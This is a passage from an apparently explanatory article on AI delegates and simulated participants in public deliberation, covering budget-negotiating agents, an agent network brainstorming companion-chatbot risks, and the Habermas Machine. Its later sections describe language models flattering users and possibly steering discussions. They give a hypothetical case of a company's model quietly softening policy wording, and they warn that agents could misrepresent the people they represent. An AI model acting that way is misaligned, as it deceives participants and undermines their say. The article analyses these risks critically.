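similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

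An invented person gained influence by telling their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its demands in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and less if they were built on Mistral Large. In a public process, a citizen's say could therefore depend on which company's model represented them and how well they could instruct it. Limiting message length and randomizing the speaking order would remove some of these advantages.

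When the agents had to write a policy in words instead of dividing a budget, they always agreed at the earliest possible moment. The researchers switched to budgets partly to produce disagreement. An organiser who relied on the written policies might have concluded that the public had no serious disagreements about the subject.

### AI as risk panel

Simulated participants can also look for harms. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried this for companion chatbots. Their software starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asks a language model in each role who else the chatbot would affect, which adds roles such as parent and clinical pharmacist. Each role becomes an agent, which lists risks after reading the lists of a few connected agents. To find unusual risks, the software favours agents that link otherwise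 separate groups. It identifies them by how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. The parent, for example, connects family life with schools and technology.

For comparison, 45 AI practitioners had thought of 244 risks in workshops, without help. The researchers matched these with the risks from their own network and from simpler AI methods. The evaluation used only the 108 practitioner risks (44 percent) that had a match. Experts rated the network's matched risks as more novel than those from a single language model, by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. But the comparison excluded any harm that no practitioner had thought of, so it can't show that the network found anything the practitioners had overlooked. One of the network's most novel risks was that users might rely too much on the chatbot, a concern that members of the American public had already raised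 in 2023.

A second experiment tested whether the software's list helped real people to think. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from the practitioners' risks and six from the network's. They listed the immediate consequences of companion chatbots, then the consequences of those, and then a third layer:

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
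|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

This is the best evidence so far that simulated participants can help real ones, though it comes from only 11 teams. The researchers counted and sorted the risks the teams listed but did not report whether the additional risks were plausible or serious. No team started from a blank page or from a list written by people a chatbot had harmed.

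### Harms, values and having a say

An organiser can check a suggested harm no matter who suggested it. If an agent playing a pharmacist warns that a chatbot might misread instructions for taking a medicine, an engineer can test the chatbot. The danger is treating the list as complete. More than half of the practitioners' risks had no match, and local knowledge, such as knowledge of the lorries going to an incinerator in East Liverpool, is probably harder still for a model to supply.

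Learning what people value is harder, because the organiser can't check the answer without asking people. A delegate has an advantage over a simulated stranger because it starts from an interview with the person it represents. But people may change their minds when they hear a good argument, and the delegate has to guess whether its user would have. In the budget study, participants' own preferences moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their delegates' discussion. Some of this movement may be because people don't give exactly the same answer twice.

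Predicting people's views perfectly would still not give them a say. Most citizens would object to closing the polling stations even if a computer could predict every vote correctly. A simulated participant can't complain, withdraw consent or suffer from the decision. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, which used data from the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, argues against replacing the public with simulated participants in policy decisions.

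Delegates are a more difficult case, because people already let lawyers and elected politicians speak for them. A client who stays silent in court still has a say, since she chose her lawyer, can find out what he said and can dismiss him. An AI delegate might meet the same conditions if its user chose it and monitored it. Low and colleagues fear that agents could otherwise misrepresent people while creating "the appearance of broad participation", and that those people might never notice.

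### Minority views, steering and who supplies the model

Many critics worry that AI systems will under-represent minority views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that language models' summaries do this, and that the summaries also depend on the order in which the model receives people's comments. However, the Habermas Machine's first statements gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave them more. The machine still has to predict each person's preferences, and such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. A fair voting rule can't make up for wrong predictions. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

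An AI system may also steer a discussion. Language models tend to flatter their users, and Enríquez and colleagues report that people regard a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased. The researchers would let AI translate, simplify and point out agreement among statements that people have written, but are warier of letting it write the agreement, as the Habermas Machine does. That system's developers looked for signs that slanted statements had shifted participants' opinions and found none, but their volunteers were not deciding anything. Campaigners with a real law at stake would have more reason to manipulate the system, for example by exaggerating their views.

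The objection is most serious when the subject is AI itself, because an AI company may supply the tool that measures what people think of AI companies. Google DeepMind's researchers built the Habermas Machine and wrote most of the study of budgets for AI safety, in which Google's Gemini model drafted the final budgets. Nothing suggests that they skewed the results. But suppose members of the public discuss whether AI companies should pay for outside inspections, and a company's model changes "must pay" to "should contribute to". The change could come from an unintended tendency in the model, and participants might approve the softer wording without noticing.

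An independent organiser could reduce this risk by publishing the prompts, using models from several companies and letting participants vote between the final text and a version written by a person. Using several models may not add much variety, though, because the opinions of Habermolt's outside agents were so alike. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run a mediator.

The usual answer to all these objections is to have people check what the AI writes, but this only works if they do it. Five people can easily compare a statement with their own opinions, but nobody can compare one with 1,000 opinions in an evening, and most Habermolt users didn't correct even their own agent. Checking is therefore most reliable when the group is small, or when the organiser asks each person to approve what an agent has written before it counts.

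A more cautious approach is to use simulated people only for preparation. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes testing a study's questions on simulated participants from different social groups before any human answers them, to catch questions that people might misunderstand. Zhou and colleagues likewise want organisers to run their software before a workshop and use the results to decide whom to invite. They warn against giving its output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real people.

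Preparation can still influence the result, as a briefing can. In the chatbot experiment, teams that started from the network's list named an average of 3.5 risks about failures and limitations of the AI system, while teams that started from the practitioners' list named none. Teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more risks about privacy and security. An organiser could limit this effect by asking people to write down their own worries before showing them the AI's list.
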